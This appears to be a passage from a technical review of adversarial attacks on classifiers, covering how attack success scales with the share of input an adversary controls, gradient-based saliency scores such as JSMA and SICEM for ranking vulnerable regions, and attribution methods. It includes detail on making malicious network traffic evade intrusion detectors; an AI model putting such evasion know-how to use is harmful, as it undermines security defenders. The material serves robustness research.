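Plotting attack success against ε gave a separate curve for each region size. Plotting it against ε·(d/n) for ℓ∞ attacks, or ε·√(d/n) for ℓ2 attacks, made the curves nearly coincide on all three datasets. This is good evidence for the rule, especially since the derivation doesn't guarantee that it holds for a nonlinear network.

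They also found that success fell markedly only when the adversary controlled less than about 10% of the features. The rule has no threshold at 10%, and the point where success starts to fall depends on the adversary's budget, so 10% is not a safe limit. For example, if an attack that controls every feature needs ε = 1/255 and the adversary has 8/255, the rule predicts that the adversary can lose seven eighths of the features before the attack fails.

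The rule fails for ℓ1 budgets. In that case q is infinite, so (d/n)^(1/q) is 1, and the rule implies that the size of the region makes no difference. But the best ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier puts the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, and a small random region probably doesn't contain that coordinate.

Godfrey and colleagues therefore tried a different estimate, which compares the largest of d normally distributed random weights with the largest of n. For 78 of the 784 pixels in a digit image, the estimate is about 1.3 times the full-control budget. It helped for the smallest regions of the digit images but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacks succeeded less often at the largest ℓ1 budgets than at smaller ones. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so the optimiser was probably failing to find attacks that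 existed.

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the rule on models from 2025 or 2026. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes and found that adversarial examples needed less distortion as resolution increased. But their adversary always controlled the whole image, so the experiment tests the effect of n when d = n, but not the effect of the share d/n.

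### Random directions instead of random features

The ℓ2 version of the rule is older. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied an adversary who can add any combination of m random patterns to an image. Each pattern may change every pixel, and the possible changes form a random m-dimensional subspace. They proved that, for a linear classifier with d features, the smallest successful change is about √(d/m) times the smallest change with full control.

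Random patterns avoid the problem of a region that misses all the important weights. Even if one feature has all the weight, nearly every random pattern changes that feature a little, so the result holds for any weights. For two classes and at least 250 patterns, the required budget is within about 15% of the predicted value with at least 70% probability.

The proof extends to nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure how sharply it bends by finding the largest ball that fits against it on either side. A smaller ball means greater curvature. The permitted curvature is proportional to m/d, because an adversary with fewer patterns has to move the input further to reach the boundary, and a slight bend matters more over a longer distance.

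The prediction was tested on four networks of the time, using 1,000 images for each. When m was 1% of d, the predicted budget was 10 times that of full control, and the measured averages were 10.4 to 11 times. Individual images varied more, particularly for the digit network, where the standard deviation was about a third of the predicted value.

In one experiment, the adversary could add only copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. These patterns are far from random noise, and there was one for every 228 dimensions of the image. The theory predicts that such an adversary needs a change about 15 times as large as one with full control does. The attack still made a network output "pineapple" with a change too faint to see. If full control needs only a minute change, one 15 times as large may still escape notice.

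### Why two subspaces of the same size can differ

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) explain when a small subspace is useful to an adversary. They take the gradient of the score at an input, scale it to length 1 and measure the length of the part that lies in the subspace. This length, the alignment, is 1 if the adversary can follow the gradient exactly and 0 if every available direction is at right angles to it.

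For a linear classifier with an ℓ2 budget, the adversary needs the full-control budget divided by the alignment. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input has an alignment of about √(k/d), which gives Fawzi and colleagues' result again. If the alignment is 0, no change of any size helps. (In a neural network, a large enough change might, because the gradient changes along the way.)

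The same measure applies to ordinary regions, where the alignment is ‖w_S‖₂ / ‖w‖₂. In the six-feature example, feature 1 has an alignment of 0.82 and feature 3 has 0.20, although each is one sixth of the input. The rule for random regions gives 0.41 for both, which is about half the correct value for feature 1 and twice the correct value for feature 3.

Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse subspaces chosen using gradients. They collect gradient directions from many inputs and keep the k directions that account for the most variation. If these account for a share s of the variation, the typical alignment is around √s. For example, suppose ten directions account for 40% of the variation in the gradients of a network with 784-pixel inputs. An adversary who uses them has an alignment of about 0.63 and needs roughly 1.6 times the full-control budget. With ten random directions, the alignment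 would be 0.11 and the adversary would need about nine times the full-control budget.

For sufficiently smooth networks, one paper derives a lower limit on the share of inputs that an adversary can flip, meaning change the predicted class of, by altering them only within a given subspace. One-step attacks flipped at least that share in every case tested, both on simulated data and on a network that tells handwritten 0s from 8s. Of the main gradient directions, the first accounted for far more of the variation than any other. Adding that single pattern to test images flipped a share of them that grew rapidly with the allowed size of the change.

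SimBA, a black-box attack from 2019, has been cited as evidence that control of a small subspace is enough for an attack to succeed in practice. It succeeded on more than 98.6% of ImageNet photographs by changing as few as 1,665 random features out of about 150,000. That is around 1% of the input, well below the 10% at which Godfrey and colleagues saw success rates fall.

### Random features in network traffic

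These results all concern images. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, studied intrusion detection, where a classifier labels a record of a network connection as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. They used NSL-KDD, an old but widely used dataset with 41 features. The adversary wanted malicious traffic to look benign.

For each number of controllable features, they chose at most 1,500 random sets and attacked 317 malicious records through every set, nearly 17.7 million attacks in total. As the adversary controlled fewer features, the success rate began to decline at about 12, or 29% of the input, and was just under 50% at five. The model classified most of these records very confidently, so an adversary might do better with ordinary records.

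The 12 features here aren't directly comparable to the 10% found for images, because the budgets are different. The intrusion attack limits which features can change, but not the total size of the changes, so the adversary can't compensate for controlling fewer features with a larger ε. Success depends on whether the random set contains features that work. Suppose, for example, that any one of five particular features is enough to disguise a record. A random set of five features includes at least one of them about 50% of the time, and a random set of 12 does so 84% of the time.

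Real adversaries may control a large share of such records. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) counts 42 of 82 features as controllable in a corrected version of a newer dataset, CIC-IDS2017. However, the adversary has fewer than 42 separate choices, because the 42 include the mean, standard deviation and variance of packet length, which a sender cannot set independently. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) cites earlier findings that attacks can overstate the practical risk when they change each feature freely.

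An attack's success can fall much sooner when the adversary controls a fixed region of the input rather than a random one. *NetGuise* (2026) describes an attack on traffic classifiers that alters only the first 30 packets of a connection. The table shows the results when the classifier read more than 30 packets.

| Packets the classifier reads | Share the adversary controls | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
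|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 50 | 60% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| 100 | 30% | 26.1% | 46.4% |

Targeted success almost halved while the adversary still controlled 60% of the packets. Some of the fall may have other causes, because each classifier also reads a different number of packets, and the later packets may contain better evidence about the traffic. Even so, a defender shouldn't assume that an adversary with more than 10% of the input will do nearly as well as one with all of it.

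### What changes when the adversary can choose

An average over random regions is of little use to a defender whose adversary can pick the region. Godfrey and colleagues note that particular subspaces probably give higher success rates than the random ones they used, and the linear formula gives a rough estimate of how much higher.

The earlier adversary controls 50 of 500 features. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the 50 largest make up about 26% of the total absolute weight and 44% of the total squared weight. If we ignore headroom, the budgets are as follows.

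| How the adversary gets 50 of 500 features | ℓ2 budget, relative to full control | ℓ∞ budget, relative to full control |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| By choosing the largest weights | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |

An adversary would gain more from choosing which features to control if a few features had most of the weight, and would gain nothing if all the weights were the same size. Finding the best set of features is harder in a neural network, and sparse attacks are attempts to solve this search problem.

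An average success rate also doesn't show how success is distributed across images and regions. Suppose attacks through random regions succeed 50% of the time. If half the images are vulnerable through every region and the other half through none, choosing the region doesn't help the adversary. But if every image is vulnerable through half of its regions, an adversary who can choose the region will succeed every time. Godfrey and colleagues tried one random region per image at each setting, so their success rates are compatible with either possibility.

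Sheatsley and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of features matters a great deal for network records. In some cases, changing three well-chosen features in the same way across the test set made the classifier mislabel more than 80% of the records. An adversary limited to five random features achieved less than 50%. The gap is large, but its exact size means little because the two experiments used different records and counted features differently. The chosen features included the type of service, because connections that used internet chat were nearly always benign in the training data.

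Recent research on images also finds that well-chosen directions work much better than random ones. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 images and looked for the shortest change to each that altered a CIFAR-10 classifier's prediction, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, mostly over the first few directions. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction. In one trained on adversarial examples, a common defence, they became noticeable at about the 20th.

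Fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of these directions and found that the decision boundary was usually still close. They counted only combinations that reached the boundary before any pixel left its valid range, which could be as few as 40% for the ordinary network. The typical distance is therefore probably greater than they report.

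These results also show where the linear formula stops describing the network well. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine independent directions that affect which class wins, one for each wrong class. If pixel values had no limits, a search on such a classifier would find nothing after those nine. The search on the network kept finding nearby boundaries up to the 50th direction, so the network's slopes must change considerably even over short distances. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) argues from theory that adversarial changes are inherently low-rank, meaning that they can be built from a few basic patterns. Those patterns can still cover the whole image, so an adversary who controls only a small area may be unable to use them.

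## How can gradients rank the regions of an input by vulnerability?

In a linear classifier, the weights inside a region determine how useful the region is to an adversary. A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but its gradients at a given input can serve the same purpose. Anyone with access to the model can compute the gradients, turn them into a score for each feature and add up the scores in any region, without running an attack. How well the total indicates a region's vulnerability depends on how the score combines the gradients.

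### The Jacobian-based saliency map

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced an early and widely used score of this kind. The score is part of the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted sparse attack that repeats four steps.

1. Compute the slope of every class's logit with respect to every feature. This table of slopes is the Jacobian. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ten classes, it has 7,840 entries.
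2. For each feature, find a, the slope of the target class's logit, and b, the sum of the slopes of all the other logits.
3. Give the feature a score of zero if a is negative or b is positive. Otherwise, the score is a × |b|. The full set of scores is the saliency map.
4. Raise the feature with the highest score by a fixed step, then return to step 1 with the changed input.

The attack stops when the classifier outputs the target class or when the number of changed features reaches a limit. The sign conditions in step 3 keep only features whose increase would raise the target logit and lower the sum of the other logits. Reversing both conditions finds features worth lowering.

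The loop is greedy. It always takes the feature with the best current score and never undoes a change, so it can change more features than necessary.

Papernot and colleagues first define the score using probabilities rather than logits. Because probabilities always add up to 1, b equals −a, so the second sign condition is redundant and the score is a². In their experiments they used logits, the outputs of the layer before the softmax, because the softmax produces extreme slopes that make the map less accurate. Logits don't have a fixed sum, so a and b can vary independently and both conditions matter.

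Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs, adding the two pixels' slopes before multiplying. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Each scores zero alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of about 26.6. A digit image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and larger groups would take even longer to search.

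On a small network for handwritten digits, the attack reached the chosen class in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 4% of the image on average, or about 32 pixels, turning each fully on. Turning pixels off worked in only 64.7% of attempts. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) describes versions of the attack that turn pixels on or off, using either logits or probabilities.

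Papernot and colleagues also used the map to estimate how vulnerable a whole image is, by calculating the share of features, or pairs of features, with a score above zero. When averaged over many images, this share was generally lower for pairs of digits that were harder to attack. The measure leaves out how large the scores are, and it covers the whole image rather than a region.

### Adding headroom

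The saliency map takes no account of headroom, so a pixel that can barely rise may still have the highest score.

*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) introduced Taylor JSMA, which corrects this by multiplying both a and b by the feature's headroom. The score is the product of a and b, so it includes the headroom squared.

They also weighted the slope of each non-target class by that class's probability. Suppose an adversary wants class 2 and the classifier gives classes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. Lowering class 1's probability is useful and lowering class 3's achieves almost nothing, but the original map counts the two equally. The weighted attacks were faster than JSMA and changed fewer features. A sparse attack by Carlini and Wagner changed even fewer, but took more than 50 times as long on CIFAR-10.

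### From features to regions

Sooksatra and Rivas proposed a score for whole regions in 2022. They call it the Sensitivity-Inspired Constrained Evaluation Method, or SICEM. It concerns untargeted attacks, so it starts from the correct class. For each feature, let

- p be the slope of the correct class's logit,
- q be the sum of the slopes of all the other logits, and
- h be the headroom, measured upwards if p is negative and downwards otherwise.

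The feature's score is |p × q| × h if p and q have opposite signs, and zero otherwise. A region's score is the sum of its features' scores, and its sensitivity ratio is that sum divided by the sum for the whole input.

If the top half of an image has a ratio of 0.7, the bottom half has a ratio of 0.3. Adding features to a region can never lower its ratio, so the ratio is mainly useful for comparing regions of the same size. Dividing by the total also removes the effect of the logits' scale. Multiplying every logit by 10 would change no prediction but would make every undivided score 100 times as large. The much higher undivided scores for CIFAR-10 therefore don't explain why its images were easier to attack than digits, although Sooksatra and Rivas, who found those scores, suggest that they do.

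The method takes little compute. It needs two gradient computations, one for the correct logit and one for the sum of the other logits, and the results can then be added up over any number of regions.

### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier has two classes and constant slopes. Feature A has a steep slope but can change only a little, while feature B has a shallower slope but can change a lot. The margin's slope, p − q, is −5 for A and −2 for B.

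| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the correct logit, p | −2 | −1 |
| Slope of the other logit, q | +3 | +1 |
| Headroom | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Saliency map score | 6 | 1 |
| SICEM score | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Fall in margin, ε = 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fall in margin, no limit on size | 0.5 | 1.6 |

A scores higher than B in the saliency map (6 to 1) but lower with SICEM (0.6 to 0.8). If the adversary can change a feature by any amount, SICEM gives the right order, because changing B can lower the margin by 1.6, while changing A can lower it by only 0.5.

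Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, however, A is the better choice. Neither feature reaches the end of its range, so headroom makes no difference and A, the steeper feature, lowers the margin more. A remains better until the budget reaches 0.25, where each feature can lower the margin by 0.5. SICEM's order is therefore wrong for every budget below 0.25, including all the ℓ∞ budgets in its experiment.

Replacing the headroom with the budget whenever the budget is smaller gives the right order at a budget of 0.05, but not at 0.4. At 0.4, A would score 0.6 and B 0.4, although B lowers the margin by 0.8 and A by 0.5. This remaining error comes from multiplying the slopes.

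### Why multiplying the slopes is a problem

To first order, a small change in a feature moves the two-class margin by the change times p − q. The changes in the margin and in the probabilities both depend on the difference between the slopes, not their product. Combey and colleagues derive the slope of the logarithm of the target class's probability, which is a weighted sum of the logits' slopes. They then multiply the two parts of that sum, as JSMA does, because a feature with two large parts is likely to be useful. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it can go wrong in several ways.

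The product can change even if the classifier doesn't. For example, adding twice the value of feature A to both logits leaves the softmax probabilities and the margin unchanged for every input. But A's slopes become 0 and +5, so its SICEM score falls from 0.6 to zero.

With more than two classes, q combines the correct class's closest rival with classes that have no chance of being predicted. Suppose raising a feature by one unit would lower the correct logit by 1, raise the closest rival's logit by 1 and lower the logit of one of those other classes by 3. The margin would fall by 2, but q is −2, which has the same sign as p, so the feature scores zero.

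Products also distort sums over a region, because a feature with both slopes twice as steep counts four times as much. For example, suppose one region contains a single feature with slopes of −2 and +2, and another contains three features with slopes of −1 and +1 each, all with the same headroom. The first region scores higher, by 4 to 3 before headroom is included, but with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, changing it lowers the margin by only 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the second. In cases like this, where the two slopes are equal and opposite, the product is proportional to the square of the margin's slope, so SICEM ranks regions in the same order as the linear formula does for an ℓ2 budget. That order may be wrong for an ℓ∞ budget.

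SICEM's sum of products also differs from JSMA's score for a pair of pixels. The two pixels in Papernot and colleagues' example score about 26.6 as a pair under JSMA, but SICEM would give zero to each pixel and to the region containing both.

For an ℓ∞ budget, a more direct score multiplies the absolute slope of the margin by the budget or the headroom, whichever is smaller, and sums the results over the region. With ample headroom, this ranks regions exactly as the linear formula does. It orders A and B correctly at every budget and needs only one gradient computation per rival class. In a real network, any such score is reliable only while the slopes stay roughly constant.

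### Testing the score on halves of images

Sooksatra and Rivas tested SICEM on 200 random images from MNIST and 200 from CIFAR-10. They trained one convolutional network for each dataset, with accuracies of 99.4% and 85.6%. For each image, they asked whether the top or the bottom half was easier to attack, and compared SICEM's answer with the results of four white-box attacks:

- JSMA, which could change at most 5% of the features,
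- the one-step fast gradient sign method, with ε raised from 0.02 to 0.16 in steps of 0.02,
- an iterative version of the one-step attack, with the same budgets, and
- Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack.

A half counted as easier to attack if the attack succeeded only there, or if it succeeded in both halves but needed a smaller change there. For the results by class, SICEM's scores were averaged over each class, and the halves were compared by the attacks' success rates, with ties broken by the average size of the change.

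| Agreement with SICEM | JSMA | One-step | Iterative | Carlini and Wagner | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, by image | 64.5% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-10, by image | 72.5% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 74.5% | 72.35% |
| MNIST, by class | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, by class | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |

With two options per image, random guessing would agree with an attack 50% of the time on average, and between about 43% and 57% of the time in 95% of experiments with 200 images. The results by image are therefore better than chance, but SICEM was still wrong for roughly one image in three on MNIST and more than one in four on CIFAR-10.

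Some of these figures probably come from fewer than 200 images. An agreement of 67.8% is impossible with exactly 200, so some images must have been left out. On MNIST, the one-step attack succeeded on 15.8% of images through the top half and 15.4% through the bottom half. At least 69% of images therefore resisted it through both halves, and for those images neither half counted as easier to attack. If only about 60 images remained, guessing could have produced an agreement anywhere from 37% to 63%, not far below the reported 67.8%.

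The results by class are weaker evidence for MNIST. An agreement of 70% means 7 digits out of 10, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time. The four attacks aren't independent tests either, because mostly the same halves were easier for each. SICEM was right in 27 of the 40 combinations of class and attack (67.5%), while always answering "top" would have been right in 23 (57.5%).

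For CIFAR-10, SICEM was right in 35 of the 40 combinations (87.5%), while always answering "top" would also have scored 57.5%. Guessing by coin flip would get all ten classes right about once in a thousand tries, so this result is hard to attribute to luck. SICEM's clearest success was with cars, where the bottom half's score was about three times the top half's. The one-step attack on cars succeeded 95% of the time through the bottom half and 29% through the top.

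SICEM failed most clearly on the digit 1. The bottom half scored nearly twice as high as the top half, yet all four attacks worked better on the top half. The same happened with the digit 4, though the scores were closer.

(The success rates by class can't all come from the 200 images described. JSMA's rate of 99.91% for the digit 1 requires more than 1,000 images of that digit.)

### Does the score suit sparse attacks less well?

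Sooksatra and Rivas conclude that SICEM is less suitable for ℓ0 attacks such as JSMA. They reason that SICEM measures slopes at the original input, while an ℓ0 attack changes a few features by a large amount. This reasoning is plausible, but the agreement figures don't support their conclusion. JSMA never has the lowest agreement of the four attacks, and in three of the four rows its agreement is higher than the average of the other attacks.

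For several digits, JSMA succeeded slightly more often when it could change only half of the image than when it could change all of it. On the digit 9, it succeeded 99.6% of the time with the bottom half and 98.7% with the whole image. An adversary with full control could have made the same changes, so the greedy search must have missed them. Sooksatra and Rivas attribute this to JSMA ignoring headroom, which can lead it to use its limited number of changes on pixels whose values barely move. This is a weakness in the attack, and it doesn't show that SICEM ranks regions badly for a better sparse attack.

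SICEM also counts features that the adversary should lower, whereas the paper's version of JSMA only raises features. We should therefore expect some disagreement between the two even if SICEM's score is accurate.

### What the experiment leaves open

An adversary who controls half of a digit image controls 392 pixels, and errors in the scores of single pixels have a good chance of cancelling out over a region that large. A sticker or a single sensor covers much less, and the experiment doesn't show whether SICEM can find the best small region among hundreds of candidates.

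Sooksatra and Rivas expected the score to work better on larger images, because attacks on larger inputs need smaller changes to each feature. They left a test on ImageNet to future work. The evidence for this trend comes from comparing two datasets that also differ in subject matter and in the networks used. Contrary to the trend, agreement with the one-step attack by class was lower on CIFAR-10.

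Both networks were trained without adversarial examples. The experiment didn't compare SICEM with any simpler score, such as the sum of absolute slopes, so it is unclear whether the product or the headroom contributed to the agreement.

### Gradient maps on robust models and larger images

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, tested some of these points with a simpler map. They used ten combinations of model and dataset, including four ImageNet models, and all the models were trained to resist attacks. For each pixel, the map averages the absolute slope of the correct class's logit over the three colour values. It doesn't use the other classes or headroom.

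In Shirian and Vadaei's attack, the adversary could change every pixel, within limits on the total ℓ1 change and on the change to each colour value. They added a term to the attack's objective that rewards changes to pixels with above-average scores and penalises changes elsewhere. Success rates were 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than those of the best of three standard attacks adapted to the same limits. The attacks they compared placed only about 11% of their total change in the top-scoring 10% of pixels, close to the 10% expected if location made no difference. When the attack used the pixel scores, the share was 19% to 30%.

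A gain like this doesn't prove that the map identifies the right pixels, because concentrating the budget anywhere might help. The attack was therefore also tested with no map, with the scores shuffled at random, and with the order reversed.

| Success rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Shuffled map | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Reversed map | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
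| Smoothed map | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Gradient map | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

The shuffled map accounts for 31% to 43% of the gain, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on which pixels are sensitive. On CIFAR-10, even the reversed map helped. The rest of the gain depends on the gradients, which is fairly good evidence that gradients at the original image contain useful information about location, even in large images and robust models.

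The smoothed map preserved at least three quarters of the gain, even though smoothing blurs the differences between neighbouring pixels. The useful information therefore seems to be mostly about which areas are sensitive, and less about which exact pixels are.

On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate peaked at 20.6%, then fell to 14.7% as the weight on the map increased further. Shirian and Vadaei also report that an adapted version of a specialised ℓ1 attack remained stronger than theirs. Because their adversary could always change the whole image, the experiment doesn't test whether a region's total score predicts the success of an attack confined to that region.

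### Other recent scores for regions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 score regions more simply than SICEM does. *PBCAT* (2025), a method for training object detectors to resist patches, divides a randomly placed patch into smaller pieces and averages the size of the gradient in each. It then trains the detector against changes to the top-scoring half. Averaging removes the advantage that summing gives larger regions. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas some earlier methods ran the model again for every candidate location.

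*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses a measure close to SICEM's ratio. It divides an image into the main subject, the area meant to carry the attack, and everything else, and reports the normalised size of the gradient in each. It uses these figures only to describe a finished attack, not to guide it.

A more direct approach is to take a small step in one region and measure how the loss changes. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with a single gradient step, on models that read an image along with text and write an answer. The method requires running the model again for each region, but it accounts for any change in the slopes along the step, which a sum of slopes at the starting point misses.

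An adversary without access to gradients can instead rank regions by covering them. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, masks one square at a time and measures how much the meaning of the model's answer changes. The most sensitive squares differed between models, so scores computed on one model may not apply to another. Masking may also rank the squares differently than making the most harmful change to each one would.

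Other scores account for factors that gradients don't measure. *IAP* (2025) scores every possible patch position by weighing the model's vulnerability there against how easily a person would notice the change. The most sensitive region may be a poor choice for an adversary who needs to avoid attention if people also look at it closely.

*OmniPatch* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to decide where to place patches. It studies networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and finds the class of object whose pixels have the most uncertain labels on average. In the linear formula, uncertainty is a rough guide to the margin an attack must overcome, while gradients show how quickly changing a region can reduce that margin. Uncertainty can help rank regions only when different parts of the image have their own labels, because when a classifier gives the whole image one label, the margin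 is the same for every region.

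## Are the regions a model relies on the same as those that attacks change?

A gradient score estimates how much the output would change if a feature changed. Explanation methods usually compute an attribution instead, which measures how much a feature contributed to the classifier's actual output. Attributions sometimes show where a classifier is vulnerable, but they can differ completely from gradient scores, so the features a classifier relies on are not always the best ones to attack.

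### An important feature with no gradient

Suppose a classifier reads two features, each between 0 and 1, and its margin is

margin = 2 · min(2x₁, 1) − 5x₂ − 0.9

At the input (0.9, 0.1), the margin is 0.6. Feature 1 is saturated, meaning small changes to it make no difference, because the first term stays at 2 for any x₁ above 0.5.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the margin | 0 | −5 |
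| Attribution, if an absent feature equals 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Attribution, if an absent feature equals 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Margin after attacking this feature alone, ε = 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Smallest change that brings the margin to zero | 0.55 | 0.12 |

If an absent feature counts as 0, feature 1 has by far the larger attribution. Yet an attack with ε = 0.2 can change the prediction through feature 2 but not through feature 1. An adversary who can lower feature 1 by more than 0.55 can also change the prediction.

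Attributions also depend on the value used to replace an absent feature. Changing this value from 0 to 0.5 reverses the ranking, even though the classifier and the input stay the same.

### Four ways to compute an attribution

**Occlusion** covers a region with a filler value, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls. The attributions in the table come from this procedure. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* that a black filler changes bright pixels the most, so the explanation favours them and may leave out a dark dog. Occlusion can also miss features that can substitute for each other. In the earlier example f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) at (1, 1, 1), features 2 and 3 each get an attribution of zero, although changing both changes the prediction.

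**Grad-CAM** works inside a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, or channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class's logit over all positions in channel Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, then computes

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

and stretches the result to the size of the image. It removes nothing, so it needs no filler. It assumes instead that each grid position reflects the matching part of the image and that one weight suits a whole channel. The ReLU also discards evidence against the class. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* uses Grad-CAM only as a qualitative tool, and notes that it neither measures the size of the attack gradient nor establishes that a region caused the output.

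**Integrated gradients** starts from a baseline input x′ that represents "nothing there" and moves in a straight line to the real input x. The attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average slope for feature i along the line

and the attributions add up to the difference in score between x and x′. This deals with saturation, because the line usually passes through inputs where the slope isn't zero. From a baseline of (0, 0), feature 1 in the example has a slope of 4 for the first 56% of the way and 0 after that, so its attribution is 0.9 × 4 × 0.56, or about 2.

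The baseline is again an assumption about absent features. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) proposes starting the line at an adversarial example, so that the attributions identify features that change the decision. The attack with ε = 0.2 on both features moves the example to (0.7, 0.3). With that baseline, the attributions are 0 and 1, which match the attack results but not the occlusion results.

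**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint reward among players. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over every order in which the n features could join:

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

If absent features equal 0, the three features of f get 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so features 2 and 3 no longer get 0. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so tools estimate the average from a sample of them. They also need a rule for filling in absent features. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares a fixed baseline, values drawn from the data regardless of the features present (marginal filling), and values drawn from the data given those features (conditional filling).

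### Comparing importance maps with attacks

In *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images*, Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues (2020) looked for both kinds of region in the same images. They used VGG16, a convolutional network, on four two-class problems. They took the region of importance from a class activation map, a close relative of Grad-CAM, and defined the region of attack as the pixels that the fast gradient sign method changed by more than a threshold.

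Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the regions a model relies on with those that attacks change, using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps. It averaged 0.19 to 0.30 for single images and was never above 0.1 for maps that combined all the images of a class. But the fast gradient sign method moves nearly every pixel by the same ε, so the size of a change is weak evidence of whether the attack needed it. The researchers also don't report how similar two unrelated maps would be.

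In their second, more informative experiment, they blanked out an area that was in the region of attack but not in the region of importance, then ran a new attack on the modified images. If the attack depended on that area, accuracy under attack should rise.

| Accuracy | Before blanking | After blanking |
|---|---|---|
| Infected blood cells, under attack | 5.9% | 46.1% |
| Healthy blood cells, under attack | 7.6% | 45.1% |
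| Cats, under attack | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Dogs, under attack | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Cats, no attack | 99.0% | 85.4% |

For the blood cells, blanking hardly affected accuracy on unattacked images, so the attack depended partly on pixels that the classifier did not need. For the pets, blanking gave no protection, possibly because the same area was blanked in every image of a class. That approach suits photographs of single cells better than photographs of pets in varying positions.

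In *Visualizing the Emergence of Intermediate Visual Patterns in DNNs*, Li, Wang and Zhang (2021) measured how an attack on VGG-16 changed which image regions mattered. The attack used 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of only 1/255. Most of the regions that strongly indicated the wrong class in a late layer after the attack had only weakly indicated the correct class before it. In a dog photograph, some unimportant regions became strong evidence for "cat", some important regions changed from evidence for "dog" to evidence for "cat", and other important regions stopped mattering.

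This doesn't prove that the adversary needed to control those unimportant regions. The attack could change every pixel, and each position in a late layer responds to a wide area of the image, so the pixels responsible may have been outside those regions.

Still, there is good reason to expect new regions to become important. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives that the direction of the smallest successful perturbation depends on the gradient maps of both the true class and the rival class. The linear formula also depends on both classes, since it uses the difference between their weights. A map of the evidence for "dog" leaves out the places where an adversary could add evidence for "cat". *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) likewise reports that after an attack, the map for the true class barely moved, while the map for the wrong class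 changed and came to dominate.

*Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) examined 608 adversarial images, each changed in only one small region. Gradient maps of these images overlapped with the changed region more than randomly chosen pixels did. Such a map can help an investigator find where an attack took place, but a defender can't use it to learn in advance where an attack would work, because it is computed from the attacked image.

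### Shapley values for the parts of an attack

In *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) applied Shapley values to the attack instead of the prediction. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and defined v(S) as the size of the perturbation an attack needed when it could change only the squares in S. An attack must be able to change something to work, even when S is empty, so they added a border the adversary could always change.

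For example, suppose an attack needs a perturbation of size 12 if the adversary controls only the border, 4 if they also control square A, 6 if they control square B instead of A, and 3 if they control both squares and the border. Adding A reduces the required size by 8 if A is added before B and by 3 if it is added after, so A's Shapley value is the average reduction, 5.5. B's is 3.5.

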